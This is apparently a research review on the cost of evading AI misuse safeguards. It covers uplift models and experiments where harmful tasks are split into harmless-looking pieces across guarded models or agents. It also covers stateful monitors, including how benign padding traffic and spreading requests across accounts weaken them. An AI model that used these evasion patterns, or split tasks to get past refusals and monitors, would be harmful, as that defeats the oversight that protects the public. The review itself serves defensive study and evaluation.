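A safeguard doesn't have to cost an attacker more than the crime is worth. It only has to cost more than the AI service saves compared with the attacker's outside option. Let c₀ be the cost of the best route without the service, c₁ the cost of using the service with no safeguards, and e the evasion cost. A sensible attacker pays whichever is smaller:

c₀ or c₁ + e.

The service stops being useful to the attacker once the evasion cost e reaches c₀ − c₁, the amount the service would save him. Suppose a fraudster hopes to steal $1 million and could use an AI service to save $300 on a freelance programmer. A $300 evasion cost removes his reason to choose the service over the freelancer, even though $300 is trivial beside $1 million. The fraud may still happen, but the service no longer makes it easier.

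Two different situations can therefore look the same when we measure only uplift. In one, a strong safeguard cancels a large benefit to the attacker. In the other, an open-weight model offers almost the same help as the company's own service, so even a weak safeguard is enough to reduce that service's uplift to zero. Total harm may be much higher in the second case.

Uplift also depends on whose products count as alternatives. Suppose five companies offer equally capable and unguarded models. Removing any one wouldn't reduce misuse, because attackers could use the other four, so each company can truthfully report no uplift. If all five strengthened their safeguards together, misuse might fall sharply. Clymer and colleagues compare the risk if a company releases its assistant with the risk if it doesn't. This comparison suits a decision about one product but can miss how much companies could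 reduce misuse by acting together.

### How the uplift model works

Clymer and colleagues estimate the annual harm from one kind of misuse by novices, such as attempts to make a particular weapon. They count something as an attempt only if the person spends more than two weeks on it. The model combines how long people are willing to work with how likely they are to succeed in that time:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

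Here a is the expected number of attempts, and D is the average damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how many attempters will spend time t, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends that long. The integral adds up the chance of success over all attempters, from those who soon give up to those who persist for months.

The success curve p(t) has three versions, for no assistant, an unguarded assistant and a guarded assistant. Uplift is the risk with the guarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant. The paper's equation for the risk with no assistant mistakenly uses the unguarded assistant's curve, although the text defines the correct one. Taken literally, the equation would make the uplift of any guarded assistant zero or negative, because safeguards can only lower success compared with an unguarded assistant.

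Safeguards enter the model as lost time. If an attacker normally sends Q requests a week, r requests take r/Q weeks. Let E(r) be the extra time spent getting past the safeguards for those requests. Then

guarded success at (r/Q + E(r)) = unguarded success at r/Q.

An attacker who spends six weeks on the task and another six evading safeguards therefore has the same chance of success after 12 weeks as an unhindered attacker has after six.

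Experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage, people's persistence and their chances without AI. They use tests of the model's capabilities to estimate the unguarded curve. Testers provide the evasion time. They may split a request into parts and combine answers from any number of conversations, so the estimate can include decomposition attacks. The company adds a time penalty, based on a separate team's attempts to get around identity checks, for each ban the testers would have received. It doesn't ban their accounts because constant bans would slow the search for jailbreaks.

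### A worked example

Suppose a harmful task takes 20 weeks without AI and six weeks with an unguarded model, and anyone who puts in the required time succeeds. Of 100 people who attempt it, 50 are willing to spend at least six weeks, 20 at least 12 weeks, and five at least 20 weeks.

| Situation | Weeks needed | Successes | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI service | 20 | 5 | n/a |
| Unguarded service | 6 | 50 | 45 |
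| Safeguard adds 6 weeks | 12 | 20 | 15 |
| Safeguard adds 14 weeks | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Safeguard adds 30 weeks | 36, or 20 without AI | 5 | 0 |

*Invented figures, applying the method of Clymer and colleagues.*

The first six weeks of delay stop 30 people, and the next eight stop another 15. Delay beyond 14 weeks stops nobody else, because the remaining five can do the task in 20 weeks without the service. The extra delay would still burden legitimate users, so a company that cared only about this task would have no reason to add it.

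The last row needs a small correction to the model. Clymer and colleagues assume that attackers keep making the same requests however long evasion takes. With a 30-week safeguard, their formula would count only people willing to spend 36 weeks. If there were none, it would give an uplift of minus five, which would mean the service had prevented crimes. The correction avoids this by letting each attacker choose the faster route.

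The answer also depends heavily on numbers that nobody can observe well. If 35 people, rather than 20, would spend 12 weeks, the six-week safeguard leaves an uplift of 30, twice the figure in the table. Few people have attempted mass-casualty attacks, and those who gave up quietly left little evidence of how long they tried.

Clymer and colleagues call their model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and accept that some of its assumptions are false, such as that attempts are independent and that an assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. They think an uncertain model is usually better than none, and suggest choosing assumptions that overstate the risk. But a developer who takes this too far and repeatedly reports danger where there is little may impose needless restrictions and lose credibility.

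### Wealthy and ideological attackers

Profit-based models work badly for people who want to cause damage for its own sake. Schechter and Smith note that terrorists benefit from destruction whether or not they carry anything away, and may feel they have less to lose if caught. The uplift model can include ideological attackers, as people who will work longer than most, because it is based on how long people will work, whatever their reasons.

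Such persistence matters less if the attacker has a good alternative to the AI service. In the worked example, five people will spend 20 weeks, and no safeguard on the service can stop them. But they would have succeeded without the service, so it saves them time without increasing the number of successes.

If the attackers cannot do the task without AI, however, a safeguard that adds 14 weeks still leaves five successes, all of them due to the service. A longer delay may discourage some attackers, but some uplift remains as long as anyone is willing to wait it out. Making misuse costly therefore works least well against highly motivated attackers who have no other route, which is also where a reliable block would be most valuable.

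A wealthy group can also shorten the delay by hiring several people to work at once. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, assumes that language models would add little for governments, which already have the resources they need. That judgement, from May 2025, holds only for tasks where a government's own experts can match the best available models.

Comparing an attacker's costs with the defender's can also be misleading. *Security Without Detection* (2025) proposes protecting small connected devices by making repeated access expensive. In one set of calculations, the attacker's cost ranges from $1.10 to $312, while the defender pays about half a cent. Even the lowest figure is 220 times what the defender pays, but $1.10 will deter almost nobody who expects to gain something. The proposal does not cover governments with near-zero marginal costs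 or attacks that need only one attempt.

### Harms that need few requests

A safeguard that slows the attacker on every request works best against projects that need many requests. Suppose the six-week task in the worked example takes 60 requests, and each requires four hours of evasion. The total is 240 hours, or six 40-hour weeks. For a different harm that needs only six requests, the same safeguard adds 24 hours, or three working days. Splitting a task into more requests raises the total only if the service resists some of the pieces or makes new accounts costly.

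Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests. Their plan also gives the developer a month to repair a weakened safeguard or restrict access. This may be quick enough for a project that takes an attacker months, but it is too slow for one that takes days.

### Bypasses that attackers share

Even if testers need six weeks to find a way past a safeguard, an attacker can skip that search once someone publishes a universal jailbreak. In the worked example, the task itself then takes everyone else six weeks again, and successes return to about 50. Averaged over 30 people who share the jailbreak, the original 30 working days of searching come to one day each. The relevant evasion cost is therefore the time and money the next attacker must spend, including the price of buying the bypass from someone else.

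Clymer and colleagues simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats all safeguards. In their example, the risk takes three months to exceed the chosen threshold, because people who start using the jailbreak still need time to finish the harmful task. A developer who responds within one month is therefore fast enough. But the result depends on illustrative figures and assumes that the jailbreak doesn't lead to extra attempts, though a well-publicised one might.

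Sharing a bypass also helps the defender, because more people use it and any of them may expose it. In Schechter and Smith's model, if each use has a 5 per cent chance of exposing a flaw, the flaw lasts for 20 uses on average, whether one thief makes them all or 20 thieves make one each. Publishing the flaw makes those uses happen faster, so it tends to be exposed sooner.

This protection is weaker for split-up misuse, because a method of dividing tasks can produce different, ordinary-looking requests every time, whereas a popular jailbreak may contain recognisable text that a company can teach its filters to catch. Sun and colleagues proved that such divided requests can be indistinguishable from those of unrelated strangers when accounts are unlinked. If using the method hardly ever exposes it, the chance of exposure in Schechter and Smith's formula is close to zero, and the method becomes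 extremely valuable however much it cost to invent. Costs that every attacker pays on every use, such as the cost of opening accounts, then matter more than the difficulty of discovering the method.

### When automation makes effort cheap

Herley's reassuring conclusions rest partly on the cost of human attention. Carlini and colleagues argue that language models can remove this limit. They write the value of an attack as

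profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding a flaw and building the attack.

Software with 10,000 users is usually easier to attack than software with 10 million, but not a thousand times easier, so criminals have concentrated on popular software. They have also treated all their victims alike, because tailoring an attack required a person's attention for each victim. A language model can search obscure programs for flaws and study each victim's files for something worth money, so tailored attacks can start to scale almost as cheaply as spam.

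The researchers tested this with the models available in early 2025. In a public collection of half a million emails from the failed energy company Enron, a conventional tool found just over 300 passwords for $1.50. Language models found over 600 but cost between $60 and $100. The researchers estimated that using the models would pay off if a password was worth more than about 40 cents. In another test, they spent $270 using a model to search 200 little-used browser extensions for flaws. It reported 54, of which 19 were real and three were serious.

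That comes to $90 for each serious flaw, which they judged too expensive for extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. If the price of running the model fell tenfold, the cost would drop to $9, so an attack can become profitable without a new technique or any change in the extensions or their security.

Automation affects safeguards in the same way. If an AI agent can reword refused requests overnight, evasion that took human testers six weeks may soon take a few hours of an attacker's attention. Some deterrents, such as the need for identity documents and the risk of arrest, should weaken more slowly. Suppose an attacker in the worked example spends three of the six weeks rewording requests and three replacing banned accounts. Automating the rewording reduces the whole task from 12 weeks to about nine, and between 20 and 50 people succeed.

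Evidence from criminals' own discussions suggests that reducing the effort that crime requires does not always lead to more crime. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied a collection of more than 100 million posts from over 15 years of underground forums and chat channels. They found that AI had not significantly lowered the skill needed to enter cybercrime. Its main effects were in areas that criminals had already automated heavily, such as manipulating search results, running social media bots and some romance scams. They also found signs that AI companies' safeguards and competition among criminals were limiting growth.

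The outside option helps explain the weak effect on beginners. Low-skilled criminals had little use for AI coding tools because they could already get ready-made scripts. Hughes and colleagues, like Herley, also stress the routine work of collecting money and managing customers, which better code does not remove. If AI tools add little, even a modest evasion cost may cancel their benefit.

The study covers an early period of adoption and leaves out governments and serious organised crime. Ready-made tools also circulate freely in the market it examines. A beginner trying to make a biological weapon has no comparable supply of finished products, so an AI service could provide much more uplift, and a safeguard would have to cost the attacker much more to cancel it.

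## Experiments on what attackers gain by splitting a task

How much an attacker will spend to evade a safeguard depends on how useful the pieces are once combined. Jones and colleagues introduced the set-up that later researchers adapted to test this, presenting it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. In this set-up, a weak open-weight model sends harmless-looking pieces of the task to a strong, guarded commercial model and does the harmful part itself.

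### Combining a weak model with a strong one

In one test, the researchers gave the attacker 300 tasks, each to produce a working program with a particular security flaw hidden in it. GPT-4 judged whether each program worked and contained the flaw. Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, completed none of the tasks alone.

| Weak model | Whole task, alone | Split task, alone | Split task, with Claude 3 Opus |
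|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

*Share of tasks completed, from Jones and colleagues.*

Splitting a task without the strong model's help made little difference to the Llama models' results and worsened those of the other two. The gain therefore came from combining the models, and it ranged from 4 to 41 points depending on the weak model.

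The success rate depended more on the weak model than on the strong one. With Llama 2 70B as the weak model, replacing Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest Claude 3 model, with Opus raised the success rate only from 39.0 to 42.7 per cent. With Opus as the strong model, replacing Llama 2 13B with the 70B version raised it from 4.0 to 42.7 per cent. Attackers could therefore benefit from better open-weight models even if commercial ones stopped improving.

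Help from Opus also raised Mixtral's success rate on hacking scripts from 11 to 22 per cent. In a test with explicit images, combining models raised success from 2 to 30 per cent for scenes in unrealistic settings. Manipulative tweets also scored better, but GPT-4 simulated their readers, so that result is weak evidence about persuading real people.

GPT-4 may have misjudged some of the programs, and the researchers admit that some of them struggled to check the code without a model's help. They also did not try every jailbreak, so an untested one might have worked better than splitting. Brown and colleagues later pointed out that newer guarded models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, do not refuse the published example tasks, so an attacker using those models would have no reason to split them.

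### Fifty questions that guarded models refuse

Brown and colleagues built their 2025 benchmark, which they later revised, from questions that guarded models refuse and weak models get wrong. GPT-4.1 wrote 4,800 candidate multiple-choice questions in biology. The researchers kept the 4,042 on which several strong models agreed about the answer. Claude refused 1,227 of these, and only 50 of those were questions that weak open-weight models usually got wrong. These 50 were about 1 per cent of the candidates. (An appendix describes 7,500 candidates, which would make it 0.7 per cent.) The researchers also produced 15 questions on cybersecurity.

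This selection makes help from a strong model easy to detect, because the weak models score close to chance without help. It also makes the questions unusual. For about 96 per cent of the questions that Claude refused, weak models gave the right answer at least some of the time, so a guarded model would have had less to add.

In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, split each question and combined the answers. It could send the guarded model up to twelve requests per question. The researchers gave four jailbreak methods a similar limit, and also tried splitting questions with a version of Qwen they had trained to do this.

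| Guarded model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Split by ordinary Qwen | Split by trained Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 45.3% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 41.6% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 52.8% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 52.0% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% |
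| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 82.0% | 81.2% |

*Share of the fifty biology questions answered correctly, from Brown and colleagues.*

Splitting had its clearest advantage against GPT-5, which refused nearly every direct question and resisted the jailbreaks better than the other models did. Splitting also beat the best jailbreak against o3 and GPT-4o, but the best jailbreak did slightly better against the other four models. The test had only fifty questions, so a score near 50 per cent could easily have been 7 points higher or lower on a different set.

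GPT-5's score rose from 1.3 to 50.6 per cent, but the attacker gained much less than that, because a refusal scores zero while guessing among four options scores 25 per cent on average. Qwen scored between 28 and 33 per cent when it split the questions and answered the pieces itself, so GPT-5's help added about 17 to 23 points. If the attacker knew some answers and guessed the rest, a score of 50.6 per cent would mean it knew about a third of the answers.

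The gain shrinks further if the attacker has a better open-weight model. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, answered 73 per cent of the questions both on its own and with GPT-5's help. An attacker using it alone would therefore do much better than one who combined the small Qwen model with GPT-5. Another large model, Qwen2.5-72B, improved from 68 to 78 per cent with GPT-5's help. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 34 to 71 per cent, but it had refused some questions when asked directly, so an attacker who removed its guardrails would start from a higher score and gain less.

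Gains were also smaller on the cybersecurity questions, partly because the guarded models refused fewer of them in the first place.

### Why a correct answer is not yet harm

A multiple-choice test lists the right answer among the options, but someone planning an attack has to work out the answer without such a list and has no answer key to check it against. If a project depends on four facts and the attacker has a 50.6 per cent chance of getting each one right, the chance of getting all four right is under 7 per cent. The attacker may not discover which ones are wrong until the project fails.

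The answer key is also uncertain, because Brown and colleagues treated agreement between models as a sign of correctness. However, scores on their questions closely follow scores on other difficult biology tests, with a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean an identical ranking of models. This suggests that the benchmark measures biological knowledge, though not whether someone can obtain materials, carry out laboratory work or recognise a failed experiment.

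### Larger models and partial refusals

Liao and colleagues had models write full answers instead of answering multiple-choice questions. They took 600 harmful goals, 50 in each of twelve areas ranging from cheating in exams to bioterrorism. An open-weight model with its guardrails removed split each goal into five questions and combined the answers. The researchers changed only the model that answered the questions, then asked four other models which combined answer would help more with the harmful goal.

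Larger models generally gave more useful pieces than smaller ones from the same family. Among the Qwen3 models, the 32-billion-parameter version did better than the 8-billion version, which did better than the 0.6-billion version. The two larger Gemma 3 models also beat the smallest. The pattern was less consistent between families. DeepSeek's model did worse than several smaller models, probably because it fully refused 11 per cent of the questions, the highest share of any model tested.

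GPT-5.2 fully refused only 1.8 per cent of the questions but partly refused another 19 per cent. In a partial refusal, the model declines to help with a harmful purpose but still gives relevant information, often as advice for a legitimate use. The attacker can ignore the refusal and keep the information. A safety test that counts partial refusals as successes would therefore overstate the protection.

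The judges often disagreed about which answer was more useful. Liao and colleagues counted a win when at least three of the four preferred the same model. This happened in 81 per cent of comparisons between GPT-5.2 and the largest Qwen3 model, but four judges choosing at random would reach such a majority 62.5 per cent of the time. The evidence is much stronger for the comparison between GPT-5.2 and the smallest Qwen3 model, where all four judges agreed 84 per cent of the time.

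The researchers also scored each answer separately for how specific and convincing it was, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.98, and even the smallest Qwen3 model averaged 0.85. Either a tiny model already provides most of the help an attacker wants, or the scores don't penalise confident mistakes. The researchers didn't compare the results with direct requests or have experts check the answers, so the experiment can't show which is true.

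### What the theorem about larger models means

Liao and colleagues also proved a theorem about why better models might give more useful pieces. Language models learn to imitate their training data. Imagine a perfect imitator, whose answers follow the patterns in that data exactly. If an attacker combined its answers to k questions, the result would be harmful with some probability, R*. For a real model with probability R, the theorem gives

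|R − R*| ≤ √(kΔ/2),

where Δ measures how far the real model's answer to each question is, on average, from the perfect imitator's. As Δ falls, the real model's risk must move closer to the perfect imitator's.

Suppose an attacker asks five questions, Δ is 0.01, and the perfect imitator's answers would produce a harmful result 60 per cent of the time. The limit is then 0.16, so the real model's risk lies between 44 and 76 per cent. If Δ falls to 0.001, the range narrows to 55–65 per cent.

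Risk could also fall as models improve, since the theorem allows a model to approach R* from above. If the training data lack the information needed for a harmful task, R* may be close to zero. Safety training also complicates matters, because it makes a model's answers differ from the patterns in its training data.

The limit may also be too loose to use in practice. With five questions, it reaches 1 when Δ is 0.4, and then permits any level of risk. Δ adds up over a whole answer, so an average difference of 0.004 per word reaches 0.4 in a hundred words. The theorem describes a way better prediction could help attackers, but it doesn't estimate the risk from any commercial model.

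In a small experiment, researchers trained simple models on separate facts taken from 100 sets of everyday instructions, but left out the instructions themselves. Larger models assigned higher probabilities to the missing instructions. This result supports the idea that scale helps a model connect scattered facts, though all the models were tiny and the instructions were harmless.

### When harmless wording still gives little help

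Scores also depend on what the judges count as useful. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) developed a stricter scale with police and fraud experts. The scale gives each answer 1 to 6 points for how ready it is to use, with 1 for a refusal, 2 for generic information and 4 for material a criminal could use immediately. They used it to test fourteen models on romance scams, impersonation of company executives and identity theft.

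Harmless wording raised the average score by 0.86 points compared with openly criminal requests, and by 1.20 points on a second scale, which measured how much the information improved on a web search. Even so, 88.5 per cent of all answers scored 1 or 2 for readiness. With harmless wording, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.45 and a small Llama model with its guardrails removed averaged 3.26, so for these frauds a free model would have given criminals more usable material than Claude did.

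The experiment gives more evidence about disguising requests than about splitting them, because Mai and colleagues divided both the harmless and the criminal versions into the same stages and put all the questions for a task in one conversation. They also wrote the questions in advance, so the simulated criminals couldn't adapt to the answers. Experts estimated what a web search would provide, but nobody ran the searches.

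### Agents that carry out the pieces

AI agents are models that use software tools to complete tasks, so researchers can check what they did. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces DecompBench, a benchmark of 253 harmful tasks in a simulated workplace, such as tampering with invoices, stealing data and altering security records. GPT-4o divided each task into about six pieces. The researchers cleared the agent's conversation after every piece but kept its changes to files and databases.

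Six of the seven agents refused between 88 and 96 per cent of the whole tasks. When the researchers split the tasks, these agents refused at least one piece in only 6 to 17 per cent of tasks. The share of tasks they completed rose from at most 2.8 per cent to between 43 and 68 per cent. The seventh agent, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused few whole tasks, and its success rate rose from 16 to 32 per cent.

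These results are more concrete than scores for written answers. A task counted as complete only if it passed every check, and about three-quarters of the checks applied fixed rules, such as testing whether a particular database entry had changed. But the attacks took place in a simulated workplace, and almost half the tasks involved financial crime or tampering with records.

Agents failed at split tasks mostly because they made mistakes in carrying them out. Refusals accounted for 3 to 32 per cent of failures, depending on the agent. Newer, larger models sometimes did worse. GPT-5.6 Sol completed fewer split tasks than GPT-5-mini, and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer than Claude Haiku 4.5. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute this to overthinking, based on their reading of the agents' records, but they ran the larger models only once.

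To check that the tasks were hard enough, the researchers gave them whole to an older Llama model with 8 billion parameters and no guardrails. It failed to complete any of them, though it never refused. This shows that a weak model is not enough, but attackers can use stronger ones. GLM-5.3, one of the six agents that did well on split tasks, is an open-weight model. The researchers didn't test how many whole tasks it could complete with its guardrails removed, so their results don't show how much more an attacker could do with a commercial service.

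### What splitting costs the attacker

Splitting replaces one request with several. Liao and colleagues used five per task, Kothamasu and colleagues about six, and Brown and colleagues up to twelve. The extra requests cost little by themselves. If a service charges $10 per million tokens (the short units of text that models process), twelve answers of 1,000 tokens each cost 12 cents. The requests would cost far more if each needed a new account, but the researchers simulated separate sessions and didn't measure the cost of opening accounts.

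Running all the DecompBench tasks took about 36 hours per model when the tasks were split and 15 hours when they were whole, or about 8.5 and 3.6 minutes per task. Part of the difference is because agents refused most of the whole tasks, which left them less work. The figures are therefore a poor estimate of how much time splitting would add to a task the agent was willing to do.

Refused pieces can hinder the attacker much more, depending on the subject. In the biology benchmark, GPT-5 left about 52 per cent of the pieces unanswered and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 58 per cent. Across the wider range of subjects that Liao and colleagues tested, the eight models fully refused only 3 per cent.

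A missing piece also matters more for some tasks than for others. With GPT-5's help, the small Qwen model still chose the right option on about half the biology questions, even though GPT-5 withheld more than half the pieces. In DecompBench, by contrast, no agent completed a task after refusing any part of it. If a task needs six pieces and the model has an independent 48 per cent chance of answering each, the attacker gets all six only about 1 per cent of the time. Refusing half the pieces could therefore prevent most such attacks if the attacker had only one try at each piece. Brown and colleagues didn't measure how often GPT-5 would refuse legitimate users asking for the same pieces.

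Splitting can also make answers worse, as Brown and colleagues found with an existing set of biology questions that guarded models rarely refuse. This is probably because each piece lacks context and a weaker model has to combine the answers. On their own set of questions, which the models refuse, accuracy rose with the number of pieces. Splitting therefore helps attackers by getting past refusals, but they would get better answers by asking directly if the model would respond.

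Better models should reduce that loss. Training Qwen to split questions better took 40 minutes on eight specialised processors and raised its score with o3 from 52.0 to 68.8 per cent. The large difference between the two Llama models in the experiments by Jones and colleagues also suggests that attackers gain from models that are better at combining pieces. Agents should also make fewer mistakes, although the results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 show that progress may be uneven.

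Refusals won't necessarily become rarer as models improve, because developers decide which requests their models should refuse. A more capable model might also complete a task in fewer, larger requests, but these could make the harmful purpose easier to recognise. None of these experiments measured that trade-off.

The researchers also did not time people carrying out a harmful project. Automated splitting saves the work of dividing the task, but someone must still choose a realistic goal, check the answers, notice what is missing and do any physical work. The experiments avoided much of this work by using answer keys, automatic checks and models as judges.

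Attackers can check a result most easily when it is visible. An attacker who can see whether an agent has changed a database can start again after a failure. At the success rates of the six stronger agents in DecompBench, success would take between 1.5 and 2.3 attempts on average if attempts were independent. A biological procedure is much harder to check. If an expert needs ten minutes to verify each of six answers and a novice needs a day for each, the expert finishes in an hour and the novice in six days. Both would still have the same success rate in the experiments.

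## Experiments on monitors that link requests together

In most of the experiments on splitting, the guarded model judged each piece of a task without seeing the others. Stateful monitors have more evidence, and their performance depends largely on how easily they can find the related requests.

Most of these monitors give each request, conversation or user a suspicion score. Researchers often summarise the quality of the scores with AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect. To act on the scores, a service must choose a threshold above which it refuses requests. A lower threshold catches more attackers but also blocks more harmless requests.

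### Within one conversation

Split tasks are easiest to detect when a monitor can reread the whole conversation at each new request. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues presented such a monitor at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026 and reported a defence rate of 93 per cent. Also in 2026, Brown and colleagues tested an ordinary monitor that read one conversation at a time. At modest false-block rates, it caught essentially every attack that stayed within a single conversation. When the attacker spread the pieces across separate accounts, it caught only about 20 per cent.

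Even within one conversation, a monitor may catch an attack too late. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, built about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. In 582 of them, a user splits a harmful task into three to thirteen requests. In each harmful transcript, they marked the window from the agent's first commitment to something harmful until it carries out the overall goal. In one example, the agent commits to sending a fraudulent email at message 25 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt the agent before it had done anything wrong, and one at message 71 would be too late to prevent the theft.

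Monitors that judged the agent's actions distinguished harmful from harmless transcripts well, with an AUC of 0.95 for split-up tasks. But all 17 versions that Pramod and colleagues tested were poor at raising their first flag within the window, typically ten messages long. A late flag can still lead to a ban or an investigation, which may deter some attackers, but it doesn't stop the attacker from getting the help. The timing might differ with real agents, since a language model simulated both the agent and its tools.

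### Within one account

A single piece of a split-up task reveals very little. In their 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues tested Llama Guard, an open-weight model that classifies requests as safe or unsafe. Its AUC was 0.71 for jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 for pieces of split-up questions. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.76.

Brown and colleagues then tried judging users instead of single requests. A monitor that rereads only a user's latest requests misses the earlier pieces of a harmful task if the user sends many harmless requests after them. The researchers instead kept the 30 requests that Llama Guard had scored as most suspicious, however old, and asked a second model to judge the user from that list. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With the much smaller Llama Guard as the judge,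 it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Much of the benefit therefore depended on a capable judge.

Harmless requests weaken this defence too, because they can take up the 30 places on the list. Suppose 20 of a user's 400 requests are pieces of an attack. With an AUC of 0.76, an average of 24 per cent of the 380 harmless requests, or about 91, would score higher than a given piece. Many pieces would therefore never reach the list. Brown and colleagues found that added harmless traffic caused many more false blocks with every classifier they tried.

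An attacker has to pay for that extra traffic, but not much. At one cent per answer, 380 harmless requests cost $3.80.

### Finding related requests without an account

When the service can't rely on accounts, it has to identify related requests by their content. Software usually does this with embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings are close together. An ordinary embedding would miss the connection between the robot builder's questions about batteries and motors because their meanings differ.

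Liao and colleagues retrained a small embedding model on pairs of questions from the same task, to learn which different-looking questions tend to serve the same purpose. Their defence finds the earlier questions closest to a new one and gives them all to a language model, which infers the underlying task and decides whether it is harmful.

To test the search, the researchers took one question at a time from a pool and searched it for others from the same task. After they reworded the questions, the ten closest results included about 65 per cent of the related questions. The best ordinary embedding model found 59 per cent, despite having more than 25 times as many parameters.

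The language model Llama 3.1 8B recognised harm more often when it was given more related questions. It correctly judged 50 per cent of the questions from harmful tasks with one retrieved question and 77 per cent with five. When the researchers instead supplied five questions known to come from the same task, it judged 78 per cent correctly. With five questions, a better search would therefore add little, because the model misses some harmful tasks even when it has the right evidence.

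The search was also less accurate when similar requests served different purposes. Among 50,000 real chatbot requests, the top result came from the right task 96 per cent of the time. This fell to 77 per cent when Liao and colleagues added five similar but unrelated requests for each question. With further competing tasks added, the rate for questions from harmful tasks was 51 to 62 per cent, depending on the embedding model. Linking requests would therefore be harder for a service whose customers work on similar problems than for one with the same number of customers but more varied work.

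Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, assumed that the service has no information about who sends each request. Their system, also called TwinGate, stores two embeddings of every request. One captures the request's ordinary meaning. The other comes from a model they trained to group the pieces of each harmful task with a plain statement of that task and to keep harmless requests away from them.

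If a new request has nearly the same ordinary meaning as an earlier one, TwinGate repeats its earlier decision. This prevents common harmless questions from being blocked just because many people ask them. Otherwise, TwinGate blocks the request if its second embedding is close enough to that of any earlier request. The first piece of a new attack usually gets through because there is no earlier piece to compare it with. In one test, TwinGate first blocked an attack at piece 2.65 on average, after the attacker had collected one or two answers.

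TwinGate blocked at least one piece in more than 76 per cent of harmful tasks that were absent from its training data, while blocking fewer than 0.2 per cent of harmless requests. A monitor that reread a fixed window of recent traffic blocked more than 10 per cent of harmless requests. TwinGate cut the success rate of a live attack program from 99 to 9 per cent. Further attempts barely raised that rate, because TwinGate stored the failed requests and used them to recognise later ones.

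The harmless traffic in TwinGate's test came from general collections of instructions and conversations, with no deliberate attempt to include matched benign requests from people who wanted the same pieces as the attackers. The test therefore shows that TwinGate can distinguish requests about robot parts from requests about recipes and homework, but not whether a cyclist could still ask about batteries after a robot builder had asked about motors.

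Memory is another constraint. One of the processors used in the TwinGate experiments could store about six million requests, so it would fill up in about an hour at the system's top speed of 1,700 requests a second. By merging similar old records, TwinGate could keep a quarter as many with little loss of accuracy, and the processor would take about four hours to fill. *Magnet* (Srivastav et al., 2026) points out that conventional hackers often spread their activity over long periods to stay below detection thresholds. To catch an attack that lasts weeks, a large service would need many more processors and would have to keep information about everyone's requests for longer.

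A service could also try to work out which sessions belong to the same attacker. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (2026) tests this on a collection with 1,999,000 possible pairs of sessions, of which 1,728 shared an attacker. The 100 highest-ranked pairs included only five of those 1,728, or 0.3 per cent. Two of the top 20 pairs were correct, which is more than a hundred times better than choosing pairs at random, but a service that banned accounts on the basis of those 20 would be wrong nine times in ten.

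Relying on writing style can make such matching worse. In another test, each attacker used two styles and shared each style with other attackers. A score based only on style had an AUC of 0.27 on the hardest pairs, so it usually ranked pairs from different attackers with the same style above pairs from one attacker using two styles.

### A monitor for attacks spread across accounts

In May 2026, Brown and colleagues described an online monitor that combines suspicion scores with a search for related conversations. To test it, they built an attack in which an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, supervised several GPT-5.2 agents. The supervisor received a difficult computer security exercise and gave each agent a narrow part of it without revealing the overall aim. gpt-oss-120b solved none of the exercises alone, but between 37 and 40 per cent with the agents' help.

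The monitor first gives each new request a suspicion score between 0 and 1, based only on its own conversation. It then computes an embedding of the conversation and compares it with the centres of existing clusters, which are groups of similar conversations from all users. The conversation joins the nearest cluster if it is close enough and otherwise starts a new one. If a million past conversations formed 5,000 clusters, the monitor would make 5,000 comparisons instead of the million needed to check every past conversation.

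Each cluster keeps a list of its most suspicious conversations, without duplicates. In rare cases, a language model reviews a new request alongside the most suspicious related conversations and decides whether to refuse it. A review happens if the request is suspicious in itself or if the evidence from other sessions in its cluster is strong enough. The monitor measures that evidence by adding up the cluster's highest scores. For example, if a total of 1.5 triggered a review, five conversations scoring 0.35 each would trigger one with a total of 1.75, although none of them would do so alone.

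The researchers hid the attacks among records of coding agents, web browsing and other ordinary tasks. They counted a campaign, meaning one complete attack, as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Benign conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
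| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

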